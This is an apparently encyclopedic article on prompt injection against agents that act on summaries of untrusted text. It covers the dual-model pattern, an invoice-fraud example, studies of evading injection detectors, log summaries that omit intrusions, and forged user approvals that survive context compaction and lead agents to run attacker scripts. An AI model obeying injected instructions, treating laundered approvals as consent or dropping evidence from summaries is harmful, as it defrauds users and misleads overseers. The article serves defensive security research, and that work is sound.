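# Provenance tracking and field validation when language models act on summaries of untrusted text

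## How summaries of untrusted text reach models that can act

Provenance tracking and field validation are security techniques for AI agents that act on untrusted text. Provenance tracking records which source a piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. Field validation checks individual values, such as a date or an account number, before a program uses them. Both matter most when a system splits its work between two language models. One model reads emails, web pages or logs and writes a summary. The other uses the summary to decide what to do, and it can send messages, run code or spend money. The second model never sees the original text, but anyone who can send an email to the system can try to influence the summary.

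### The agent loop and the single stream of text

A language model by itself only produces text. It acts through tools, which are functions in ordinary software that search an inbox, for instance, or submit a bank transfer. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes the arrangement as a contract. The programmer specifies the available operations and the shape of their inputs, the model emits a structured request, and code outside the model runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation. An agent does this repeatedly. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a cycle in which the model evaluates the prompt, calls tools and receives results until the task is complete.

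Each tool result becomes part of the text from which the model generates its next tool call, so if the result is an email, the sender's words can influence that call. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in data that a model reads, worded so that the model obeys it as an instruction. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, write the model's response as $\mathcal{F}(p \| d)$, where $p$ is the developer's prompt, $d$ is the data and $\|$ means joining two strings end to end. Nothing in the joined string prevents $d$ from containing its own instructions. Their example is a bug report that describes a real flaw but also includes a passing request for an extra, unrelated file.

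Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that the comparison misleads defenders. Programmers fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately, so the database can never interpret the data as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. It predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far, and David C concluded that developers may never eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

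Developers mark where text comes from by wrapping each stretch in role tags, which label it as coming from the user, a tool, or the model's own reasoning. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how strongly those tags register inside the model. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical passages wrapped in different tags, so that only the tag could account for any difference. They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening. With correct tags, the passages of model reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning. When the researchers put the whole conversation inside user tags, the same passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. The style of the writing had more effect than the tag. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2%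 where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. Tags may still help a little, but designers cannot rely on them to stop attacks.

### The confused deputy

Computer security researchers called the resulting danger the confused deputy problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

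The compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own and its user's, and had no way to specify which to use for a given write. Hardy blamed this rather than the code that wrote the debugging output, which had been correct until the compiler gained its extra permission. A confused deputy is a program tricked into misusing its own authority. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user with no right to the billing file would have had no such reference to give the compiler.

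An agent with tools is in much the same position as the compiler. It acts with its user's authority while reading text from people who don't have that authority. David C calls language models inherently confusable deputies because the classical version of the flaw has a fix and this one may not. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves the term "confused deputy" for cases where the user lacks a permission that the agent has, as when an employee asks for everyone's salaries and an agent with access to the personnel database complies. When an agent acts on a summary, the person without permission is usually whoever wrote the summarized email, and the user may well have every right to the action.

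Splitting an agent into several parts does not remove the problem. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) points out that the same pattern can arise when one agent retrieves and summarises untrusted content, then forwards it to a more privileged agent. Compromising the reading agent can do harm even if it has almost no permissions, because the privileged agent acts on its report.

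### Willison's two models

The best-known design for splitting an agent safely comes from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2023). It uses two language models. The privileged model takes requests from the user and has access to tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the design assumes that an attacker could take control of it at any moment. A controller, which is regular software and contains no language model, sits between the two models.

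Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The controller passes the request to the privileged model, which returns an instruction to fetch one email and store it as `$VAR1`. The controller does so without passing the contents to the privileged model. The privileged model then outputs an instruction to run the quarantined model with the prompt "summarise `$VAR1`". The controller replaces `$VAR1` with the email's text, runs the quarantined model, stores the output as `$VAR2`, and sends back only a notice that the summary is ready. When the privileged model outputs an instruction to display `$VAR2`, the controller puts the summary on the user's screen, so the privileged model never processes a sentence that the sender wrote or influenced.

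Names like `$VAR2` are opaque variables, references that let a privileged model pass on a value without reading it. The value can go to a tool as well as to a screen. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a quarantined model that finds an email address in untrusted text. The privileged model calls the send function with the variable as the recipient, and ordinary software substitutes the actual address at call time.

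All of this depends on never passing unfiltered output from the quarantined model to the privileged model. If the quarantined model's job is to sort text into a fixed set of categories, software can confirm that the output is one of those categories and then pass it on. Free text can't be cleared this way, because a sufficiently devious injection can make a model's output carry the same attack, or a modified version of it, to the next model in a chain. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a commentary on the paper of that name, went further and said that any exposure to potentially malicious tokens taints the whole output. On that view, a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted, even if it looks harmless.

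The pattern keeps injected text from changing which actions the agent takes, but not what those actions contain. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) demonstrates this with a small formal model of an agent that replies to an email. Under injection, the quarantined model quotes private notes in the reply and the plan sends it as usual, so the attacker gets the notes without adding a tool call. Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". He expected it to make assistants harder to build and worse to use, and he worried that a single mistake that let untrusted text through to the privileged side would waste the effort spent on the separation.

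### Why designers let the text through

The cost of the rule is easiest to see in the notation of Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*. They divide what an agent sees at step $t$ into a trusted region $T$ (the system prompt and the user's task, for example), an untrusted region $U$, and the history of the interaction so far, $I_t$. An undefended agent chooses its action from all of it:

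$$A_t = \pi(T, U, I_t).$$

Under strict separation the privileged model chooses with an empty slot where the untrusted text would go:

$$A_t = \pi_p(T, \varnothing, I_t).$$

If the quarantined model passes nothing to the privileged model, injections are blocked, but so is everything useful in the text. Hu and colleagues tested this on 232 debugging tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software, after planting hostile instructions in the bug reports. An undefended agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 61.2% of the tasks and carried out the planted instruction in 97.0% of the attacked ones. With two models and no communication from the quarantined side to the privileged side, both the attack success rate (the share of attempted attacks that reach the attacker's goal) and the share of tasks solved fell to zero.

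That zero is largely due to the choice of task. The privileged model had the whole repository but no bug report, and it could not repair a fault without some account of what was wrong. The dual-model pattern limits other tasks far less. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues judged that it would limit an email and calendar assistant only slightly in most uses, since such an assistant should not take new instructions from incoming mail. The effect depends on whether the acting model has to know what the text says in order to choose well.

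A model that acts often needs to know what the untrusted text says. Jacob and colleagues give two everyday cases besides bug fixing. A shopping agent has to weigh product reviews by unknown customers, and a scheduling agent has to know which times the other party has offered. The scheduling agent can't compare "Friday at three" with a calendar if the phrase is hidden in an opaque variable. Showing it the raw emails makes the comparison possible but exposes it to hostile text again. In their tests, an undefended scheduling agent built on GPT-4o leaked private calendar details in 63% of the email threads where the correspondent was hostile.

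So designers compromise by filling the empty slot with something derived from $U$. Jacob and colleagues call the collection of fields passed from one model to the other a handoff, and the term also fits a paragraph of free text. A free-text summary is the most natural handoff and the easiest to build, but Willison's rule forbids it.

### What the attacker controls

A source is untrusted if an outsider could have written or altered its content, and trusted if the system's owner has decided to rely on it. These labels don't describe accuracy, so an honest supplier's email is still untrusted, and a trusted database can contain mistakes.

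Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reason that the user of an email assistant has nothing to gain from attacking a program that holds only the user's own privileges. The attacker is a third party who can send messages or calendar invitations containing any text, images and attachments. When this threat model is generalised to other agents, the attacker writes some of the text that the quarantined model reads and may know how the system works, but cannot change the user's request, the program code or the trust labels. Trust labels are machine-readable marks, kept outside the text, that record how far the system trusts a value's sources.

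These assumptions can fail. If a user copies a paragraph from a hostile web page into a request, the attacker's words arrive through the trusted channel, and Willison conceded that his defence does not work at all in that case.

Jacob and colleagues exclude misinformation from their threat model, reasoning that a false statement does not change the task the model is performing. That boundary is reasonable for a study of prompt injection but too narrow for a system that moves money, where an attacker could redirect a payment by putting a false account number in an otherwise ordinary document that contains no instructions to a model.

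### An invoice that a model can pay

For example, a company receives invoices by email, and a clerk asks an agent to pay whatever is due. A quarantined model reads each message and its attachment and produces a handoff with five fields: `vendor_id`, `amount`, `due_date`, `bank_account` and `note`, which holds a sentence or two of anything else that seemed relevant. A privileged model reads the handoff and can call a payment tool. The attacker can send the company an invoice or tamper with one in transit, but has not forged the clerk's request or altered the software.

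Similar systems exist. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents while they run, describes financial assistants that extract vendor names and amounts from invoices as structured output, which is then used to schedule payments. It warns that a hidden instruction in a legitimate-looking invoice could make the assistant replace the vendor's bank account number with the attacker's, and that employees cannot be relied on to check such details at scale.

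More recent evidence comes from working applications. In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) assembled ten independently developed open-source agent applications, including a multi-agent banking assistant that makes payments, and tested four automated attack services against them in 46 scenarios. An attack counted as successful only if the application's records proved that a violation had occurred, regardless of the agent's reply. The services had success rates between 21.0% and 25.4%, and together they broke 18 of the scenarios. The other 28 scenarios are not evidence that the agents are safe, because the benchmark measures the attack services, which may have missed existing weaknesses.

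A defender of the invoice system can label values with their origin, restrict what each field accepts, and check values before the system acts on them. The digits in `bank_account` look the same whether they came from the company's supplier register or the body of an email, so later software can distinguish the two only if a label stays attached to the value. The `note` field accepts any sentence, including one addressed to the privileged model, while a `due_date` field that accepts only a calendar date can't contain a sentence. Before any money is sent, ordinary software can compare the account number with the one on file for that vendor.

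*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) argues that that last check, made at the moment of the tool call, should consult two graphs. The delegation graph records who gave authority to whom, and the provenance graph records where content came from and where it may flow. In the invoice case, the delegation graph permits the transfer because the clerk may pay suppliers and has asked the agent to do so. Only the provenance graph shows that the account number came from a stranger's email.

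## What an attacker can do through a summary

In the invoice case, the attacker can influence the payment only through the handoff, and three faults in it would help. The `note` field could contain an instruction that the privileged model follows. A field could hold a false value, such as the attacker's account number in `bank_account`. Or the handoff could leave out or soften a fact that would have stopped the payment. For example, the real supplier may have warned earlier in the email thread that its bank details would never change by email. If the note omits that warning, the privileged model won't have the information it needs to stop the payment, even if every sentence in the note is true.

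*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies injections along nine dimensions. One that helps to separate these faults is whether an injection changes which tools an agent calls or only the content of a call or reply that the agent would have made anyway. An instruction to forward the invoice to a stranger adds a tool call that the clerk never asked for, which software could detect by comparing the agent's actions with the clerk's request. A false account number or a missing warning leaves the expected payment call in place.

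### Instructions that survive the summary

A summariser can pass on an instruction without quoting it. Invoices often contain legitimate requests, such as paying by a certain date or quoting a reference number, and a useful summary has to include them. An injected instruction worded as a business requirement can enter the summary the same way.

*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), a report for Pillar Security, documents a case of this kind in the public code repository for Google's Agent Development Kit. A triage agent read pull requests, which are code changes that anyone can propose, and its tools only let it view, label and comment on them. A more powerful agent started whenever a project member or collaborator posted a comment beginning with that agent's name, and it took the comment as its prompt. The triage agent posted from an account with collaborator status.

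Lisichkin tested the weakness in a replica of the setup. At first the triage agent ignored the injected text, because its instructions told it to follow the project's contribution guidelines. Lisichkin then wrote a pull request that met the guidelines and presented the desired comment as a routine triage step. The triage agent posted the comment, which started the powerful agent with a prompt written by an outsider. The powerful agent could run shell commands, so it could expose a token with permission to edit other people's comments and approve changes.

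Google hardened the repository but declined to pay a reward, because a maintainer would still have had to merge the malicious code. The report therefore shows how an injection can cross from one agent to another, but it does not demonstrate a compromised release. Google had meanwhile added a second pair of agents with the same weakness, and the more powerful one had a long-lived access token and a Google Cloud key in its environment. Google removed those workflows by early July 2026.

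A similar case was reported earlier, although Pillar Security describes this one as the first practical case in a production system. In November 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported findings by Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni about Now Assist, the AI agents in ServiceNow's business software. Costello deployed two stock agents, one that summarises support tickets and one that can read and change records. A user with few privileges then filed a ticket containing a prompt injection. When an administrator asked for the ticket to be categorised, the summarising agent invoked the record-changing agent, which copied a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. The company told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation.

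An injected instruction can also pass through several steps before it causes harm. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) describes staged injections against two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The injected content travelled through files the agents wrote, their memory and work they delegated to sub-agents. In one scenario, an agent had to reconcile a shop's refunds with its orders. The injected content reached a consequential action three steps after it entered, while the rest of the work remained intact. After review, the researchers kept 479 pairs of clean and attacked runs. Because the set was selected, it can't be used to estimate how often such attacks succeed. The examples are still useful to designers because they show that one of the system's own agents may have written the text that triggers a harmful action.

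### False values

A false value can reach the handoff in two ways. The attacker's document may list the attacker's account, and the quarantined model copies it accurately. Or the document may list the right account while an injection makes the model report a different one. Comparing the handoff with the document would expose the fraud in the second case, but only an outside record such as the supplier register can reveal it in the first. An injection detector would also miss the first case, because the document contains a false number but no injection. Later steps may also depend on the number. In branch steering, false data leads an agent down a permitted but harmful branch of its own plan.

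Checking the account number does not show whether the company owes the money. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) discusses a bill from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that plants injections in ordinary agent tasks. The bill contains an instruction for a banking agent to also pay the attacker a fixed sum. A list of approved payees blocks that transfer because the attacker's account is not on it, but it would not block an injection that pays a listed biller a second time. In the invoice case, a copy of an old invoice with a new `due_date` could have the right vendor and account and a plausible amount.

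### Omissions and the security-log study

The most direct evidence on omission comes from computer security, where analysts use language models to read logs of network activity. Attackers write parts of those logs by attacking, because the server records the web addresses they request, the usernames they try and other text they choose. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested what happens when that text includes an injection, so that the same log entry contains both the evidence of an intrusion and the attempt to hide it.

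The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini label log entries, summarise them or recommend a response. For each task, they generated 200 synthetic entries, 120 of them malicious, and added an injection to one attacker-controlled field in each malicious entry. They tried four kinds of injection. In a direct override, the attacker tells the model to disregard its instructions. In a persona hijack, the attacker claims the authority of, say, a security administrator. In context manipulation, the attacker imitates the structure around the data, for example with a fake end-of-log marker and a forged conclusion. An obfuscated payload is an instruction written as encoded text.

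They also compared four setups. The naive setup placed the log fields directly in the prompt. The structured one wrapped each field in tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The sanitised setup kept the tags and replaced suspicious keywords. The constrained setup kept the tags, dropped the keyword filter, and forced the output into one of a few fixed templates.

For summaries, the researchers counted an attack as successful if the output followed the injected instruction, omitted the intrusion, or reached a harmless conclusion that the log contradicted:

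| Injection | Naive | Structured | Sanitised | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Persona hijack | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Context manipulation | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Obfuscated payload | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Context manipulation was the most effective attack on summaries, but the researchers counted no explicit "benign" labels under any setup. The 96% came from summaries that omitted the attack, softened its description or concluded that nobody needed to act. A monitoring program that looks for a changed verdict would have passed nearly all of them, because a summary can mislead its reader without giving a verdict. The program could notice a missing SQL injection attempt only by looking for it in the original log, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

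Fixed templates did not solve this, because the model still had to choose one. The injection had already influenced how the model read the log, and in 38% of cases the model chose a template that favoured the attacker. An invoice system that replaced the `note` field with a choice between "routine" and "needs review" would have the same weakness. Limiting the field to these two options could keep an attacker's sentence from reaching the privileged model, but an injection could still make the quarantined model choose "routine".

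The researchers define the explicit-label measure for the classification task but don't explain how they applied it to free text. One successful summary they quote calls the log entry benign, so their count was probably narrow, and a broader word search might catch some of the 96%. The experiment also had no condition with malicious entries but no injection, so it did not directly measure how often the model overlooks attacks on its own. The obfuscated payloads are a rough substitute for that condition. They had no effect on any summary, which suggests that GPT-4o mini normally reported the intrusions and that the context manipulation caused the omissions.

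Context manipulation was less effective on the other tasks, where it made the naive setup label 17% of malicious entries benign and recommend no action on 39%. Persona hijacks were more effective on labelling, getting 68% of malicious entries labelled benign. These rates all come from one small model released in 2024, and newer models may resist the same injections better. The gap between verdict and evidence depends less on the model, since writing any free-text summary means choosing what to leave out.

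Defences can cause omissions too. A model that learns to ignore anything resembling an instruction may drop a sentence that belonged in the output, such as the supplier's request to confirm new bank details by telephone. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) uses 252 agent scenarios with inserted text and distinguishes runs in which the model obeys the text, processes it as data or ignores it. It marks an ignored case as silent if the model drops the text without acknowledging it. A measure of attack success alone would count this silent omission as a complete success for the defence.

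### ORBIT's summary as a defence

Some designers use a summary to clean untrusted text. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing the security of multi-agent systems, includes a dual-model defence that works this way. The software wraps every tool the privileged model can call, sends the tool's raw output to a quarantined model, and gives the privileged model only the resulting summary. Other untrusted observations, such as the initial contents of a web page, go through the same process.

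ORBIT sensibly instructs its quarantined model to ignore commands in the content, describe them neutrally if they matter, leave out long quotations and untrusted web addresses, and add a warning line if something looks suspicious. But the separation between the quarantined and privileged models then depends on the quarantined model following these instructions while it reads hostile text. Willison's rule against passing free text to the privileged model avoids that dependence. ORBIT also lets the quarantined model copy plain facts such as filenames and numbers word for word, which would let a false account number through.

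Hagag and colleagues tested the defence against users who make harmful requests, agents that an attacker has already compromised, and agents that collude. Attack success on harmful browser requests to the model Qwen3-235B fell from 36% to 9%. On requests to write malware, it fell from 11.2% to 8.8%, which is within the margin of error. When a compromised coding agent tried to insert a vulnerability, attack success fell from 72% to 48%, with overlapping confidence intervals. For colluding agents, it fell from 30% to 24%, also within the margin of error. On coding work with no attacker present, the defence reduced the share of issues that the agents resolved by 9.2 percentage points, because the summaries lost information that the privileged model needed.

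None of these experiments tested indirect prompt injection, the threat that the summaries are meant to stop, although ORBIT supports such tests. In the browser experiments the harmful request came from the user, so removing a third party's instruction cannot explain the drop to 9%. The attacks also followed fixed templates, and Hagag and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes static defences look stronger than they are. The results establish that summarising worsens performance in ordinary use, but not how often an injection would survive the summary.

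### Filters and injection detectors

Another common defence is a detector, a separate classifier that checks text for injections. In the invoice system, it could inspect the email before the quarantined model reads it, the handoff before the privileged model reads it, or both. Detectors are easy to add because neither model has to change.

Whether an instruction in a document is an injection can depend on what the user asked for. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document that contains an instruction to send a completed report to a certain address. Sending the report is correct if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but if the user asked for a summary, it means an injection has succeeded. A detector without access to the user's task cannot distinguish the two cases.

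Attackers can also search for wording that a detector accepts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned with knowledge of the defence. For the detectors, they used a genetic algorithm in which a language model proposed variations of an injection. After each attempt, the algorithm used the detector's decision and confidence score to choose which versions to develop further. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Human attackers in a competition with more than 500 participants also found hundreds of injections that got past the detectors.

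Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary workplace notes. A detector strict enough to block them would also block harmless messages, so Nasr and colleagues see detectors as useful mainly against unsophisticated attacks. Their attacker had generous feedback, including confidence scores that a criminal sending invoices to a company would probably not see. But several of these detectors are publicly available, so an attacker could practise on a private copy.

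In the same study, Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON treats the call as coming from the data. The attack succeeded in 95% of cases, using injections that told the model to behave normally whenever it was summarising. Chang and colleagues describe an invoice containing a similarly conditional instruction, which takes effect only if the user asks to pay. Testing how a model summarises a document therefore does not establish how the document will affect the model during another task.

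*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test of seven defences, including PromptGuard and PIGuard. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the success rate of the most successful attack against each defence averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Part of that increase may come from the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable.

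Their explanation is that these defences judge text the attacker controls, so the attacker can keep the goal and change the wording. They instead trained a model to reason at each step about whether its next tool call follows from the user's request. Each of the six adaptive attacks then succeeded less than 10% of the time. This approach suits injections that add a new task, but a payment to the wrong account is harder to catch because the clerk did ask the agent to pay the invoice.

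False alarms limit detectors even when nobody is attacking. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) ran detectors on harmless tool results from AgentDojo. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of them and would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks, while PIGuard flagged 29.5% and would have stopped 59.8%. Other detectors flagged almost nothing. Results on ordinary prose did not predict results on tool output. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.2% of emails, but 66.9% of the JSON records (a structured format of named fields) in a second benchmark. This detector could therefore do well in a company's test on incoming mail and still block many of the handoffs made from that mail.

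Ordinary software can do better when it can check for specific values. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets under nine defence configurations, adjusting its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each response before delivery, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The defenders in that test knew which secrets the output must not contain. The invoice system can similarly check `bank_account` against the supplier's registered number, but it has no such reference for the `note` field, because no register lists the warnings that a summary of a particular email thread should include.

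## How summarising removes the record of who said what

An agent that runs for hours has to summarise its own work as well as other people's emails. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and every request, reply and tool result takes up some of it. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) describes the usual remedy, context compaction. When the conversation nears the limit, the software around the model pauses the agent, has a language model summarise everything so far, and replaces the conversation with the summary, from which the agent continues.

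Model providers offer conversation summarising as a service. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Compaction* describes a version that writes a summary when the input passes a threshold set by the developer, then drops all earlier messages from later requests. OpenAI returns the compacted conversation as an encrypted item, so a developer can't read it to check for mistakes.

In the invoice system, the privileged model might work through a day's payments in one conversation containing the clerk's requests, the model's own replies, and `note` fields based on strangers' emails. Suppose a stranger claims in an email that the clerk has already approved a supplier's new bank account. If the summary lists this claim among the clerk's instructions, the model no longer has the message that would show who wrote it. This is provenance laundering, in which a rewriting step makes untrusted content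 look as if it came from a more trusted source. As *Beyond Compaction* points out, nobody can detect such an error from the compacted text alone.

### Flattened conversations and separate roles

A program stores each message in a conversation as a record, with one field for the text and another for the sender's role, such as user, assistant or tool. Some programs send these records to the summariser unchanged. Others flatten the conversation into one string, starting each message with a text label such as "[User]".

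An attacker can type those labels too. Suppose an agent fetches a web page containing a line that begins with the user's label. The program correctly stores the page as a tool result, but once the conversation is flattened into a single string, that string is the same as if the tool result had ended just before that line and the user had typed the rest. Even a perfect summariser could not tell from the string which conversation took place.

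This flaw is closer to SQL injection than most prompt injection is, and it has a similar fix. The program can escape any message text that looks like a label, altering it so that it no longer matches a real one. Or it can avoid flattening and keep the roles in their own field. It was not obvious that separate roles would be enough, because Ye and colleagues had found that role tags have only a weak effect inside a model.

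### Forged approvals in nine coding agents

In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) compared the two designs in nine coding agents. Five flatten the conversation (pi, opencode, Aider, OpenHands and Cline), and four keep the roles separate (OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue). The test conversations included a document with a forged line under the user's label, which gave the agent standing permission to download and run a setup script without asking. Dabirsiaghi ran each agent's own summarisation prompt five times on each of three frontier models, with the conversation in that agent's format.

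The main measure was laundering, which counted a run only if the summary presented the approval as the user's own and nothing in the summary pointed to another source. A language model classified the summaries, and a model from a different family gave the same classification for all 18 in a sample. Dabirsiaghi also recorded survival, meaning the approval appeared anywhere in the summary. A clean control ran the same task without the forged line.

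Summaries attributed the forged approval to the user in all 15 runs for pi, opencode and Aider, 14 for OpenHands and 13 for Cline (87% to 100%). This never happened with the four agents that have separate roles, or in any clean run. The Codex and Continue summaries often kept the forged text but attributed it to a document. Fifteen runs can't rule out a low rate in any one agent, but none of the 60 runs across the four succeeded, which is good evidence that separate roles stop this particular forgery.

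A further test isolated the effect of the label. With pi's prompt, the forged approval was laundered in 87% of runs when it carried the user's label and in 6% when the same words appeared as plain text. The choice of model made little difference. In a separate batch of 72 runs per developer, pi's laundering rate was 69% with Anthropic's model, 68% with OpenAI's and 67% with Zhipu's.

The forgery entered pi's summary in all three runs at each conversation length tested, from about 2,800 tokens to about 908,000, close to the most the model would accept. Repeated compaction did not reduce the share of pi's summaries that attributed the claim to the user, which stayed at 67% over five successive compactions.

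### From a false memory to an action

An agent does not always act on a false approval in its summary. To measure how often agents did, Dabirsiaghi gave the summaries to a simple agent that could run shell commands without approval or any other restriction. With pi's summaries and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent ran the attacker's script in five of five runs after a conversation of 26,000 tokens, but in only two of five after 112,000 or 263,000, even though the summary contained the forged approval every time.

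The agent ran the script at the same rates when the user really had given the approval, five of five after the shorter conversation and two of five after the longest, so the drop did not come from the agent spotting the forgery. Longer conversations produced summaries in which the approval was less prominent, and the agent more often investigated before running anything. An attacker can partly counter this by moving the forged line to the end of a long conversation, which raised the rate from two of five to four of five. Repeating the line four times reduced the rate to zero, apparently because the summariser treated the repeats as boilerplate.

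Dabirsiaghi also ran the attack on the real pi program with a scripted user. The agent fetched a setup guide, inspected the script it recommended and refused to run it. After compaction, the user asked the agent to carry on. The agent then ran the script in three of six attacked sessions and in none of five clean ones, which used the same guide without the forged line. With so few sessions, this is weak evidence about the rate. If the forged line had no effect, all three runs would occur in attacked sessions by chance about one time in eight.

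The recorded sessions are better evidence of how the attack works. In one, the summary kept the agent's security concerns about the script but added that the user had now approved running it. The user's next message only asked what came next, and two seconds later the agent ran the script. In the matching clean session, the summary kept the warning, and the agent asked for approval.

Whether the agent's earlier refusal survives compaction seems to matter a great deal. In another experiment, the conversation included a detailed refusal by the agent, and the attacker forged approvals, safety checks and test results. Most of the forged approvals still entered the summary as the user's, but the agent ran the script in only one of 40 attacked runs. The summariser could compare a forged safety check with the rest of the conversation, but it had nothing to check a user's approval against.

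These execution rates come from OpenAI models and a harmless test script. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 refused to summarise the attacked conversation in 10 of 18 attempts, and a script designed to steal credentials never ran, even when the agent believed that the user had approved it. A laundered instruction can also do harm without causing any code to run. When a forged line contained an instruction to leave a certain directory alone, 92% of the agents' plans avoided that directory, compared with 98% when the user had really given the instruction and 6% when nobody had. A code-review agent with such an instruction in its memory could skip the file that contains a backdoor.

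### Three repairs

The least effective repair was a rule in the summariser's prompt. Gemini CLI's prompt has a rule against injected instructions, which Dabirsiaghi tested in an agent that flattened its conversations. The rule reduced laundering from 53% to 46% with Anthropic's model (a relative reduction of 13%) and from 83% to 62% with OpenAI's (25%). With Zhipu's model the relative reduction was 30%, and 60% of the attempts still succeeded. A summariser can detect an injection and still copy the forged line into its list of the user's constraints, because it is meant to record those constraints.

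A check in ordinary code worked better. Even in a flattening agent, the program still has the user's real messages in memory. After the summary is written, the code can compare every claim attributed to the user with those messages and relabel any that lack support. Requiring an exact match relabelled between 72% and 100% of the legitimate content, because summaries paraphrase. A more flexible version relabelled a claim only if it resembled the untrusted text more closely than anything the user had written. It caught 77% of the laundering and wrongly relabelled 2% of 324 legitimate claims. A stricter setting caught 82% but wrongly relabelled 9% of the legitimate claims.

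The legitimate claims came from only four sessions, and none of the attacks was adaptive. Dabirsiaghi expects that an attacker who imitated the user's wording would probably get past the check. In the invoice system, the attacker might only need to copy the phrasing of the clerk's usual payment requests.

Escaping the labels removes the cause. Dabirsiaghi reasoned that escaped text should behave like the plain-text version, which was laundered in 6% of runs with pi's prompt, but did not report testing a repaired agent. The remaining rate would depend on the prompt, since 28% of the plain-text attempts were laundered with Gemini's prompt when its rule was removed. None of the nine agents escaped the labels or had the code check. Dabirsiaghi reported the flaw to the developers of the five affected agents.

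### When the summary returns as a user message

Keeping the roles separate protects the text on its way into the summariser, but the program must also give the finished summary a role. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and every time the program put the summary back into the conversation as a user message. The code of eight other agent programs and libraries does the same, including Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, which had resisted the forged label.

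This matters when other software relies on user messages to decide what an agent may do. Progent has a language model turn the user's request into a list of permitted tool calls, which ordinary software then enforces. Fei and colleagues tested it on a case much like the invoice fraud. A user gave the agent a landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which listed a different account but contained no instruction. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent.

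When Progent worked from the summary, it permitted a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another, but it never did so when it worked from the user's own messages. The summary listed the attacker's account alongside the legitimate one, and Progent treated the whole summary as the user's words.

The summarising models were much better at recognising injected instructions than false data. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 produced 220 summaries that kept an attacker's account number from an injected instruction, and they marked the number as suspicious in 219. When the number appeared as ordinary data, they mostly left it unmarked. A false account number is harder to spot because it looks like a real one, whereas an instruction addressed to a model looks out of place in a bank notice.

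Fei and colleagues proved a limit on any system that judges such a record from text alone. Let $P_L$ be the probability distribution of everything the system reads when a legitimate source wrote the record, and $P_A$ the distribution when an attacker wrote it. Let $p_L$ and $p_A$ be the probabilities that the system then permits an action using the value in the record, such as a payment to the listed account. Then

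$$p_L - p_A \leq \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A).$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when a reader could always tell them apart. The system's decision depends only on the text, so it can't distinguish the two cases better than the text allows. If the attacker imitates genuine records perfectly, the distance is 0, and the system permits the forged value exactly as often as a genuine one. Information from outside the text can change this, but a better summariser or a longer prompt can't.

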